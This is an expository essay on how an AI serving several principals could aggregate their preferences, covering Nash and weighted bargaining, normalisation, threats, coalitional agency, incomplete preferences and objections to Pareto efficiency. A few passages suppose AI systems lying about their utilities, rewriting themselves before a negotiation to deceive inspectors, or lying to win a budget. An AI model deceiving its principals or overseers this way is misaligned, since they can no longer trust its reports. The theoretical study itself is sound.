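If some parties should count for more, we can raise each gain to a power. Let gᵢ be party i's gain over the disagreement point, and let the weights v₁, …, vₙ add up to 1. The weighted geometric average is

G = g₁^v₁ × g₂^v₂ × … × gₙ^vₙ.

Equal weights give Nash's solution. Kıbrıs notes that the weighted versions satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. If every weight is positive, any option that maximises G and gives everyone a gain is efficient, because a change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise G.

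The converse also holds for a convex feasible set. Take any efficient outcome at which everyone gains, and call the gains p₁, …, pₙ. As with every efficient point of a convex set, it maximises some weighted sum, with linear weights w₁, …, wₙ. Set

vᵢ = wᵢpᵢ / (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ).

Each geometric weight is then the share of the weighted sum that comes from that party. For any other feasible gains g,

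Σ vᵢ log(gᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ log(Σ vᵢgᵢ/pᵢ) = log(Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢpᵢ) ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, and the last because p maximises the weighted sum. The left-hand side is log G at g minus log G at p, so no feasible outcome has a higher G than p. Converting geometric weights to linear ones means dividing each by that party's gain, so wᵢ is proportional to vᵢ/pᵢ.

| Agreement on the tariff | Linear weights (EU : candidate) | Geometric weights (EU : candidate) |
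|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum, 0.25 | 50 : 50 | 60 : 40 |
| Nash, 0.33 | 46 : 54 | 50 : 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, 0.38 | 45 : 55 | 45 : 55 |

Someone who can pick the weights afterwards can therefore justify any of these agreements with either kind of average. The two averages differ when we fix the weights first. In the cake example with linear utilities, a geometric average with weights of 51:49 gives the two people 51% and 49% of the cake, while the same weights in a linear average give one of them everything. This makes the geometric average especially useful where the frontier is flat.

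It also rules out some efficient outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma with mutual defection as the disagreement point, no geometric weights select the outcome where one player exploits the other, because the victim would be better off without an agreement. Without lotteries, geometric weights can select some options that no linear weights select. For example, if the options are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5), and disagreement gives both players zero, equal geometric weights select the third. But geometric weights cannot select every efficient option that linear weights miss. If the first two options were (4, 1) and (1, 4), the third would still be efficient, but one of the others would have a higher geometric average whatever the weights.

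### Setting the weights by range or by variance

A group can also keep the sum and set the units in a principled way. Range normalisation rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. Variance normalisation rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same spread around their own average. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls a method individual if each person's scale depends only on that person's own utilities, as in both of these normalisations. It classes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions as collective methods, because their implied weights depend on everyone's utilities.

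In the tariff negotiation, both utilities already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation weights them equally and gives a tariff of 0.25. If we treat every tariff as equally likely, the candidate's utilities are less spread out than the EU's, so variance normalisation gives the candidate about 22% more weight. This raises the tariff to 0.375, close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky result.

Demski's main concern is exaggeration. Under range normalisation, people gain by reporting every option as either perfect or worthless, which turns the method into approval voting, where each voter approves or rejects each option. Under variance normalisation, such a report spreads the person's utilities further apart, so the method shrinks them. Demski says people then do best by reporting honestly, provided everyone agrees on how probable the outcomes are. The voting theorist Jameson Quinn warned Demski against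 the method, partly because of this assumption of shared beliefs. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* nevertheless favours variance normalisation, on the ground that it most plausibly gives every individual an equal say.

Both normalisations violate contraction independence, and even an option with no chance of being chosen can change the result. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat moral theories as bargainers inside one undecided person. In one of their examples, a grant-maker is torn between a theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

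| Proposal | Value if all sentient animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat research, since the leaflets are better on one theory and equal on the other. With equal weights and range normalisation, disease eradication beats cash transfers by 1.4 to 1 if the rat proposal is absent. If someone submits it, the first theory's range grows from 10 to 70, the normalised differences between the other three options shrink on that theory, and cash transfers win by 1.86 to 1.83. The winner changes in the same way under Nash's rule if we put the disagreement point at each theory's worst option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that both methods avoid the problem if we use only efficient options to set the range or the disagreement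 point.

### Where the disagreement point comes from

In a real negotiation, the disagreement point is whatever would happen if the talks failed, and it can matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose the owners and workers in the earlier trade policy example can pay each other. If protection is the status quo, worth 4 to the owners and 9 to the workers, Nash's rule selects free trade and splits the surplus of 1 equally, so the owners get 4.5 and the workers get 9.5. If free trade is already in force, there is no surplus to split and the workers stay at 2.

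When one AI serves many users who have never negotiated with one another, no fact determines what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same difficulty with moral theories and consider several candidates for the disagreement point: everyone's worst outcome, a default such as doing nothing, or a lottery that puts one randomly chosen party in charge. In the tariff example, tossing a coin to decide who sets the tariff would give each side an expected utility of 0.5. Using 0.5 instead of 0 as each side's disagreement utility raises the tariff under Nash's rule from 0.33 to 0.37. When users share a resource such as computing time, dividing it equally is another natural baseline.

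Threats are the most serious problem. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cover them. In Demski's example, two people are splitting a dollar, and one can destroy $20 of the other's money at no cost. If carrying out that threat is the disagreement point, the victim gains at least $20 from any agreement. Nash's rule therefore gives the threatener the whole dollar, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them about 95 cents. If the victim could also pay from savings, Nash's rule would give the threatener $10.50.

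Demski concludes that bargaining rules would favour powerful people who are willing to use their power, and would give animals little consideration because they can do humans little harm. One could exclude threats by defining disagreement as what the parties would do if bargaining were impossible, but Demski expects people to respond by misreporting or even changing their preferences. Normalisation avoids threats because it has no disagreement point, but it does not determine how to split a dollar. Demski leaves open whether any method can both avoid threats and determine such a split.

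For an AI provider, a lottery over users or an equal division of resources seems the safest baseline, because users cannot change it by threatening each other. The provider must still decide who counts as a user and what share each one starts with. Nash's rule therefore still requires a judgement about how much each person matters, but it moves part of that judgement from the weights to the baseline.

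### Is a geometric average a preference?

In Diamond's kidney example, the product of the two patients' expected utilities is 0 if either gets the kidney for certain and 0.25 if a coin toss decides. A geometric rule therefore ranks the toss strictly higher, as Diamond did, and violates the independence axiom. Defenders of the sum conclude that the rule is a decision procedure and should not be called a group's preference. *On The Independence Axiom* replies that independence is the most contestable of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, also rejects the axiom when he argues that a group need not be a utility maximiser.

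The violation causes practical problems. A group that reapplied the rule after each coin toss would want to toss again, and nobody would ever get the kidney. The rule's answers also depend on how one groups decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who is torn between two moral theories and faces two choices. One choice is far more important under the first theory, and the other is far more important under the second. If the person applies Nash's rule to each choice separately, a coin toss decides both, and the expected score under each theory is 0. If they make the two choices together, the rule follows each theory on the choice that matters most under it, and the score under each is 9 out of a possible 10. An equal-weight sum gives the better result either way. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a normalised sum to bargaining, although they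 do not count the violation of independence as an objection in itself.

Defenders of geometric averages answer with the example of a couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. Suppose they have the following utilities, measured from a disagreement point of zero.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
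| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If California were impossible, they would choose Boston. With the offer pending, they plan to move to California if it comes and must choose a fallback in case it doesn't. With Boston as the fallback, their expected utilities are 2 and 8.8, for a product of 17.6. With Atlanta, they are 2.2 and 8.2, for a product of about 18.0. They choose Atlanta because Bob already does well if the offer comes. This violates independence, which requires that adding the same chance of California to both options not reverse their order.

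A critic might try to exploit the couple by waiting until the offer falls through and then proposing to move them from Atlanta to Boston for a small fee. A couple that judged the matter afresh would pay. Defenders reply that the couple has a good reason to refuse, because Alice accepted a plan that mostly favoured Bob on condition that she would get Atlanta if it failed. If Bob could reopen the question whenever luck went against him, she would have had less reason to accept the plan. Critics respond that Bob could have promised to compensate Alice in money instead, which would leave both better off. That is true when money can make up for the loss, but it may not when the decision is as large as where to spend one's life.

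The couple can be both fair and consistent by converting their geometric weights into linear ones. At the plan they agreed on, equal geometric weights correspond to linear weights of 8.2 to 2.2, or about 3.7 to 1 in Alice's favour. If they keep those linear weights, they still prefer Atlanta to Boston after the offer falls through, and they turn the critic down while satisfying independence. An AI serving both of them could use a bargaining rule once, to choose a complete plan, and then maximise the weighted sum that the plan implies. Where that sum produces a tie, as with the kidney, the AI would also have to stick to the result of the toss.

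## The case that a group should not be a single utility maximiser

An AI that bargains once and then maximises the resulting weighted sum has to know its principals' utilities, and the principals have to keep to the bargain. Richard Ngo argued in 2025 that real agents can rarely rely on either condition. In his theory of coalitional agency, an agent is a coalition of smaller agents that both cooperate and compete, and that may themselves be coalitions. The theory would count companies, countries and human minds as examples. Ngo thinks such a group needs a good procedure for making decisions more than it needs a utility function of its own.

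### Merging two cake-lovers

In Ngo's example, Alice and Bob each have utility equal to the amount of cake they get. With unequal weights, a system that maximises their weighted sum gives one person the whole cake. With equal weights, every way of dividing the whole cake has the same total, so even a tiny bribe can determine which one the system chooses. Suppose the cake weighs 1,000 grams and a baker offers one more gram on condition that Bob gets everything. Accepting raises the total to 1,001, so the system accepts and Alice gets nothing.

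Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whom the system will serve. The toss is fair beforehand, but afterwards the loser gains nothing by keeping the deal and has a strong reason to break it.

One critic replied that people with truly linear utilities should like the indifferent system. Suppose the same ingredients make 110 cakes to one person's taste but only 100 to the other's, and each person is equally likely to be the one who could get 110. Splitting the ingredients evenly gives each an expected 52.5 cakes, while baking only for the person who could get 110 gives each an expected 55. Ngo accepted the point but said that the arrangement fails when the bargaining is less than ideal. Both people have a reason to lie about how many cakes the ingredients would make for them, and a person who learns they will get no cakes has a reason to quit.

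### Honesty about utilities

People can also gain by lying when utilities are not linear. Suppose Alice's and Bob's true utilities are the square roots of their shares, and an AI maximises the sum of the utilities they report. Each gets half if both are honest, but Bob gets 80% if he doubles the utilities he reports.

Range normalisation would undo the doubling, but Bob could still claim that his utility equals his share, b. The AI then maximises √(1 − b) + b, which gives him 75% and raises his true utility from 0.71 to 0.87. If Alice tells the same lie, all divisions tie, and the system is as easy to sway as before.

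Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible when each member does best by following it honestly. Ngo thinks that groups whose members can't guarantee one another's honesty will want such procedures. His main example is the rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. A group could also put each member in charge of one type of decision, let a randomly chosen member decide, or vote between two options. The members would bargain over which procedure to adopt, and it could then handle decisions that nobody foresaw. If they bargained over outcomes instead, they would have to list every situation in advance.

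These procedures can be wasteful. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and Bob eats only chocolate. If Alice doesn't know this and cuts across both flavours, Bob ends up with vanilla that he won't eat. If she knows, she can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece and Alice keeps 74.5% of the cake. That result is efficient, but Alice got it by exploiting what she knew about Bob, so even cut-and-choose does not always reward the cutter for making two pieces she considers equal. Letting a random member decide rewards honesty, but if the options are worth (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3) to two members, each expects 2 when both could have had 3. Ngo himself says that choosing a leader at random is very far from the Pareto frontier.

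Another critic objected that incentive compatibility is too easy to achieve. Suppose that instead of lying themselves, members each tell the truth to a trusted agent, who then lies for them as skilfully as possible. Members have no reason to deceive their own agents, so the new procedure is incentive compatible, but it produces the same results as the old one. Economists call this the revelation principle, and it means that a procedure isn't good just because members have no reason to lie.

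However, economists also use the same principle to prove impossibility results. A reader of *Why Not Subagents?* cited one of these, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only what the item is worth to themselves. In general, no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure that gives both of them reason to be honest can ensure a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Private information can therefore make the ordinary Pareto frontier unattainable, which supports Ngo's broader point.

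### Would merging parties insist on the frontier?

The most direct reply to Ngo is that two AIs about to merge would both reject any design that left them below the Pareto frontier, because another design would be better for both. They might bargain over which efficient point to choose, but each one maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. If the frontier curves at the chosen point, they can build a system that maximises that sum. If it is flat there, they can first toss a weighted coin to decide which end of the flat part the system will pursue. The critic who made this argument expects realistic agents' preferences to be complex enough that the frontier usually curves.

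Ngo answers that the parties are limited to what they can build as they are now. He compares the merger to a marriage in which each spouse is responsible for some decisions. If they can't always talk first, some of their choices will clash, which is inefficient. They could avoid this by making one spouse a dictator who promises to consider the other's interests, but the dictator would have little reason to keep the promise. So each prefers to keep some power and accept some inefficiency. Ngo says countries make the same trade-off when they accept the inefficiency of democratic competition.

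AIs may have options that spouses lack. Two AIs could jointly supervise the construction of a third with an agreed utility function, hand it their resources and shut down. Ngo replies that this works only if their goals are written explicitly in their code, which a neural network's are not. Even with explicit goals, an AI could rewrite itself before the negotiation so that it really would be furious without cake, and an inspection would confirm its claim. Defenders of merging suggest looking at how each AI was trained, or developing ways for AIs to reveal their internals to each other. Ngo doubts that one AI could easily work out the goals of another equally intelligent one, because intelligence helps with deception as much as with detecting it.

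The two sides assume different sets of feasible outcomes. If the parties can verify each other's goals and enforce the deal, the argument for choosing an outcome on the Pareto frontier is sound, and it implies maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. If they can't, some points on that frontier are not feasible, and a procedure with divided powers may be the best they can do. Ngo describes his theory as vague and tentative, and he has no theorem about which procedures a group would agree on.

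### A committee where everyone has a veto

Unanimous consent gives a more precise example of a group without a utility function. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine choosing pizzas together. These are their utilities for each topping, except the ones they agree are best and worst:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

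They swap one pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. So they will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but they will never swap anchovy for either of those, or either of those for anchovy. Their joint preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs they neither prefer one option nor treat the two as interchangeable.

No utility function represents this committee's preferences. If having no preference between two options meant they had equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, but the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Nobody can exploit the committee by charging it for a series of swaps that ends where it started, because it only accepts swaps that make both members better off.

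Wentworth's earlier essay *Why Subagents?* argued the converse, that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite list of options, as long as those preferences contain no cycles. The essay left choices under uncertainty as an open problem, but statisticians had already studied a close counterpart. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) drops completeness from a standard list of axioms for choice under uncertainty. The resulting preferences correspond to a set of expected utilities, which plays the role of the committee.

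### Contracts that complete the preferences

Wentworth changed his mind about these committees. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that David and John can do better by giving up some of their vetoes in advance.

Suppose a restaurant sends John and David a mushroom pizza half the time and an anchovy pizza half the time. They can make one swap, either mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they keep whatever arrives. David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If both give up their vetoes before the delivery, they still get anchovy half the time, but they get pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. David's expected utility rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

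If the chances are uneven, the contract may need a random element. In the next table, mushroom arrives 25% of the time and anchovy 75%.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John gives up his, David has a one-in-three chance of losing his | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

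David would refuse the second contract, but both gain from the third. Once the draw has decided whether David keeps his veto, the committee's choices fit a weighted sum. If he loses it, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which matches a sum that gives David between a third and two thirds of the weight. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy are tied above mushroom, which matches a sum that gives him exactly two thirds.

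Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group can keep improving its position through such contracts until it behaves like a utility maximiser, provided its members have similar beliefs about which offers will come. Readers added that contracts can be expensive, and that giving up a veto is worth nothing if the swap can never happen, for example because it would mean bringing someone back from the dead.

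### Can incomplete preferences avoid waste without a contract?

The argument matters to AI safety because Elliott Thornley has proposed using gaps in an AI's preferences to make it willing to shut down when someone presses a button. If capable systems tend to close such gaps, the proposal fails.

Thornley replied to *Why Not Subagents?* that the waste comes from the committee's short-sighted use of vetoes. He suggested that the agent instead reject any sequence of swaps if an available alternative is at least as good by every member's utility function and better by at least one, and pick any of the rest. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza and knows that it can swap for anchovy and then for pepperoni. The rule excludes keeping the mushroom, because pepperoni is better for both members, but it allows the agent to stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni. The agent avoids the waste, and its preferences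 are still incomplete.

Wentworth objected that real agents don't know which swaps they will be offered. Thornley answered that agents can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. If the chance of a later pepperoni offer is 75%, accepting the anchovy gives David an expected 2.25 and John 2.5, so the agent can't keep the mushroom. If it is 25%, John expects only 1.5 from accepting, compared with 2 from keeping the mushroom, so the agent may do either.

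*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves a general version of this reply. Under its rule, an agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and excludes any that it ranked below another of them at an earlier point. An agent that plans ahead with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and the result also holds under uncertainty. The agent never has to choose something it likes less to follow the rule.

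A further worry is that an agent following the rule might gradually start to behave as if its preferences were complete. The essay compares such an agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have chosen the water. The essay proves that when an agent comes across options it had never considered, its preferences always have gaps for some sets of options, however many choices it makes. Critics respond that an agent that picks a whole plan at the start has in effect filled in its preferences at once.

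These results refute the claim that avoiding waste requires a single utility function, but they apply more easily to one agent than to a group of people. In the delivery example, Thornley's rule stops one agent with both utility functions from planning to refuse both swaps, but allows it to plan to accept both. If the mushroom pizza then arrives, the agent has no preference for keeping it, so it can still take the anchovy. John would prefer to keep the mushroom and would veto the swap, so a real committee still needs something like a contract. Even for one agent, any efficient plan in a given situation maximises some weighted sum of its utility functions, as long as the agent can randomise, but without complete preferences the weights can change from one situation to the next.

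### Markets

*Why Subagents?* presents a market as a leading example of an efficient group with no utility function. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) shows that a competitive market can be seen as computing an allocation that maximises a weighted sum of the traders' utilities. Both claims are true because the weights depend on the traders' wealth, so the sum being maximised changes when wealth is distributed differently.

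Suppose two traders have 10 loaves and 10 bottles between them, and each trader's utility is the logarithm of their loaves plus the logarithm of their bottles. In a competitive market, a loaf and a bottle have the same price, and each trader spends half their wealth on each good.

| Trader 1 starts with | Trader 2 starts with | Trader 1 ends with | Trader 2 ends with | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
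| 8 loaves, 2 bottles | 2 loaves, 8 bottles | 5 of each | 5 of each | 1 : 1 |
| 10 loaves, 6 bottles | 4 bottles | 8 of each | 2 of each | 4 : 1 |

Each result maximises a weighted sum, but no single set of weights selects both. The traders won't move from either result to the other, because one trader would lose. The market therefore resembles the committee with vetoes, and the starting wealth determines where trading stops. Argenziano and Gilboa say the weights follow the principle of "one dollar one vote".

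Insurance can remove some of this dependence. Suppose a coin toss will decide which trader ends up with 8 of each good and which with 2. Each expects a utility of 2.77, but both could have 3.22 by agreeing before the toss to share equally. The weights are then 1 : 1 whichever way the coin lands. This is the contract argument again. Wentworth and Lorell offer "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences" as an alternative title for economists, and add that if real markets lack such contracts, somebody could make money by arranging them. A trader who was poor at the start still has a low weight, because the insurance only covers future luck.

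Argenziano and Gilboa contrast the market's weights with a proposal that the economist Francis Edgeworth made in 1881. Edgeworth took the smallest improvement a person can notice as the unit of utility and counted these units equally for everyone. Suppose two colleagues want the same parking space, and one of them uses a wheelchair. Two extra steps would make a large difference to the wheelchair user but no noticeable difference to the other colleague, so under Edgeworth's proposal the wheelchair user should get the space. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that a weak condition linking society's preferences to those of individuals leads to exactly these weights. Edgeworth's unit gives people a common measure of utility, which the standard theory lacks. It doesn't solve Ngo's problem, because the colleague who doesn't use a wheelchair could pretend that the extra steps are very painful. Argenziano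 and Gilboa mention this possibility but set it aside.

### When pooling benefits every member

A group might satisfy a weighted-sum rule and still leave some members worse off than if they had never joined. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) examines when joining can benefit everyone. It models an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The paper uses this utility because developers train language models to assign high log-probability to text.

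The members can pool their distributions in two ways. Linear pooling averages their probabilities. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted average of the logarithms, converts the result back into probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The logarithmic pool therefore uses a weighted sum of the members' utilities, but it draws an outcome at random instead of always picking the one with the highest sum. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution.

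The following example has two members with equal weights. Both strongly favour outcome A but disagree about B and C.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Expected utility of each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.36 for member 1 |
| Member 2 alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.36 for member 2 |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.45 |
| Logarithmic pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.32 |

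Both members gain from the logarithmic pool because it makes their shared favourite more likely. Lee and colleagues prove that such gains are possible for groups of any size whenever there are at least three outcomes.

With only two outcomes, two members who disagree can never both benefit from pooling, because the pool always lies between their two distributions. If they give outcome A probabilities of 60% and 90%, both want A to be more likely, but the pool raises its probability for the first member and lowers it for the second. If they favour different outcomes, both lose.

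Linear pooling can't benefit every member, however many outcomes there are. Lee and colleagues compare it to choosing one member at random to be dictator, who may greatly harm the others. Under any distribution, the members' weighted average log-probability is at most the log-probability of their linear pool. The pool's uncertainty is also at least the weighted average of the members' uncertainties. These two facts prove that the weighted sum of the members' gains is at most zero, so one member can gain only if another loses.

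For some groups, even logarithmic pooling fails to give every member a reason to join, whatever the weights. If there are three outcomes, and two members each assign 98% probability to a different favourite and 1% to each of the others, any pool makes both favourites less likely than their supporters would have made them alone. A weighted sum therefore doesn't guarantee that everyone has a reason to join. The disagreement point in a bargaining rule is meant to ensure this.

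The model measures benefit in an unusual way because, when acting alone, its agents draw at random from their own distributions. An agent that maximised its utility would always choose its most probable outcome. In the example, either member could get −0.11 by always choosing A, which is better than the pool's −0.32. The theorems therefore apply to systems that sample from probabilities, as language models often do, but not directly to the utility maximisers in Harsanyi's theorem.

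Lee and colleagues also examine coalitions inside coalitions, which are central to Ngo's theory. They prove that an agent made up of smaller agents can gain by joining a group while one of those smaller agents loses. If the same holds for organisations, a merger that benefits two companies could still harm a department within one of them.

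## The case against Pareto efficiency as a criterion of alignment

A merger that benefits two companies but harms a department in one of them passes a Pareto test that counts only the companies. Critics think the test has problems beyond the choice of whom to count. Even among the people it counts, it passes outcomes that hardly anyone would call aligned, and it can fail outcomes in which everyone attends only to their own affairs.

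### Extreme outcomes that pass

Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, dates economists' attachment to the Pareto test from the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins and others persuaded them that comparing one person's utility with another's had no scientific basis. Without such comparisons, total utility had no meaning, and economists felt able to recommend only changes that helped somebody and hurt nobody. Sen objects that this leaves out distribution entirely, because questions of distribution always set one person's interests against another's. According to London Review of Books' *On Ethics and Economics*, Sen blames economists' obsession with efficiency on their refusal to compare people's utilities.

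Sen thinks rough comparisons of people's gains and losses are often easy. If the emperor Nero enjoyed watching Rome burn, we don't need an exact scale to see that he gained less than the other Romans lost. But putting out the fire is not an improvement on the Pareto test, because Nero would lose some pleasure. If he preferred the fire to every alternative, letting the city burn was Pareto efficient.

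*Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory* (Markey-Towler, 2017) gives an example in which nobody is made worse off. Suppose people care only about their own goods, and every newly discovered good goes to the same person. Each allocation is a Pareto improvement, and the economy can be efficient at every stage, even though one person grows richer without limit and nobody else gains anything. If the others minded the growing gap, these allocations would no longer be Pareto improvements, but stopping them would not be a Pareto improvement either, because the rich person would lose.

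Every outcome of a constant-sum game, such as matching pennies, is Pareto efficient. Suppose two AI systems divide a fixed budget between two departments, and each department's utility is the money it gets. Any division that uses the whole budget is efficient, even if one system lied to get all the money for its own department.

One hostile member can have a similar effect on a group of any size. Suppose a hundred people are choosing among several options, and a newcomer joins whose ranking exactly reverses Alice's. If Alice is never indifferent between two options, any change now hurts either her or the newcomer, so every option is efficient.

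Lotteries weaken this effect. If a third party whose utility is always minus player 1's is added to the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection becomes efficient among the four outcomes, because mutual cooperation would hurt the third party. But a lottery with a one-third chance of mutual cooperation and a two-thirds chance that only player 2 defects gives player 1 and the third party the same expected utility as mutual defection, and it raises player 2's from 1 to 4.33. If the third party's utility is instead minus the sum of both players' utilities, no lottery can make one party better off without making another worse off, so every outcome is efficient.

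People forming a coalition would leave out a member who brings them nothing. That is sensible, but it doesn't follow from Pareto efficiency.

### More people, fewer failures

Pareto efficiency can be a nearly useless test for a large group, even if no two members have exactly opposite preferences. Suppose there are 1,000 options and no lotteries, and each person independently ranks the options in random order.

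With two people, list the options from person 1's favourite downwards. The option in place k is efficient only if person 2 likes it more than all the options above it, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number of efficient options is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 ≈ 7.5.

With three people, the option that person 1 ranks kth must be efficient for persons 2 and 3 among person 1's top k options. By the two-person result, an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k of those k options are efficient for persons 2 and 3, so the chance that any one of them is efficient is that sum divided by k. Adding these chances for all 1,000 places gives an average of about 29 efficient options. The same step works for each additional person.

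| People | Expected number of efficient options out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |
| 20 | more than 999 |

In the last row, the chance that all twenty people prefer a particular rival to a given option is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Each option has 999 rivals, so the chance that at least one of them dominates it is below 0.1%.

Real people's rankings agree more than random ones do, which would lower the share of options that pass, as would lotteries or a longer list of options. With only two parties, the test can be very hard to pass, and the pairs of AI agents in *Mind or Message?* almost never passed it. The complaint that almost everything passes therefore applies much more strongly to an AI system with thousands of users than to two negotiators.

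Pareto efficiency is also a weaker test when people's choices are inconsistent. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, discusses people whose preferences depend on their circumstances, such as what they already own. A common approach counts such a person as preferring one thing to another only if they prefer it in all circumstances.

For example, suppose Alice would not sell a mug she owns for less than $7, but would pay at most $3 for it if she didn't own it. Bob always values the mug at $5. Neither would pay enough to buy the mug from the other, so it is efficient for either of them to have it. If Alice always valued the mug at $7, it would be efficient only for her to have it. Mandler shows that with preferences of this kind, every allocation close to an efficient one can be efficient too, and sometimes every allocation is. He recommends adding up utilities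 instead, comparing people separately for each group of goods. This can identify a single best allocation even if individuals are unsure how to weigh one group of goods against another.

Defenders reply that they never thought efficiency was enough. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* quotes an encyclopedia entry in which Sean Ingham writes that economists typically find efficiency indisputable as a necessary condition for a good policy, but few think it is sufficient. This reply answers the examples of Nero and the endlessly enriched person, because a further test can reject those outcomes. But it also means an evaluator can't conclude that an AI system that passes the efficiency test is better than one that fails. In the prisoner's dilemma, many people would reasonably prefer a system that fails with (1, 1) to one that passes with (5, 0). Sen also disputed that efficiency is necessary, arguing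 that some good outcomes are inefficient.

### The liberal paradox

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, argued that the Pareto condition conflicts with even a very small amount of personal liberty. His liberty condition requires only that at least two people each have the final say over one private matter, such as whether they sleep on their back or their side. Sen proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can meet this condition and also follow unanimous preferences for every possible combination of individual preferences.

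His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that many people considered obscene. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer that Prude had to.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
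| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The group should defer to Lewd on whether Lewd or nobody reads the book, so it should rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". It should likewise defer to Prude on whether Prude or nobody reads it, so it should rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". Together, these rankings put "Lewd reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both people prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the Pareto condition requires the opposite ranking. If each person decides for themselves, Lewd reads the book, which is the only inefficient outcome of the three.

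In an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, Alice loves blue and hates red, while her neighbour Bob loves green and hates yellow. They also detest each other, so Alice would accept a red house if Bob had to live in a yellow one, and Bob feels the same way about her. If we score each person's ranking of the four colour combinations as 5, 3, 1 and 0, we get the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection means that each neighbour paints their own house their favourite colour. An AI system that managed both houses and let the owners choose would fail the efficiency test for the same reason as two AI agents that defect against each other.

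One reply, which Gibbard developed, is that people can waive their rights. Prude can agree to read the book on condition that Lewd doesn't, and the neighbours can agree to paint their houses red and yellow. Everyone prefers the result to what they would have had without the contract, and nobody has forced them. Prude and Lewd don't need a contract if Prude chooses first, because Prude knows that Lewd will otherwise read the book, and so reads it voluntarily. The neighbours do need one, because each does better with their favourite colour whatever the other does.

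A contract would let Prude and Lewd reach the efficient outcome without violating their liberty, but they are free not to sign one. Prude would do best by only pretending to read, so somebody would have to check, and Prude and Lewd might reasonably decline an agreement that involved such checks. Someone who values their rights would then accept the inefficient outcome. An AI system that imposed the efficient outcome without asking would override both people's control over their own lives.

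Another reply is to exclude meddlesome preferences. The economist Julian Blau showed that the paradox arises only when people have preferences about one another's private choices. If Alice's views about Bob's house and his views about hers don't count, a blue house and a green house are best for both. But somebody has to decide which preferences are meddlesome. A rule that ignored every preference about other people's lives would also ignore Alice's wish that her neighbours not go hungry.

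Some people keep the Pareto condition and give up the rights. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) explains that economists normally assume any reasonable notion of social welfare satisfies the condition. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue from conflicts like Sen's that fairness should have no weight apart from people's well-being, because giving it such weight can leave everyone worse off.

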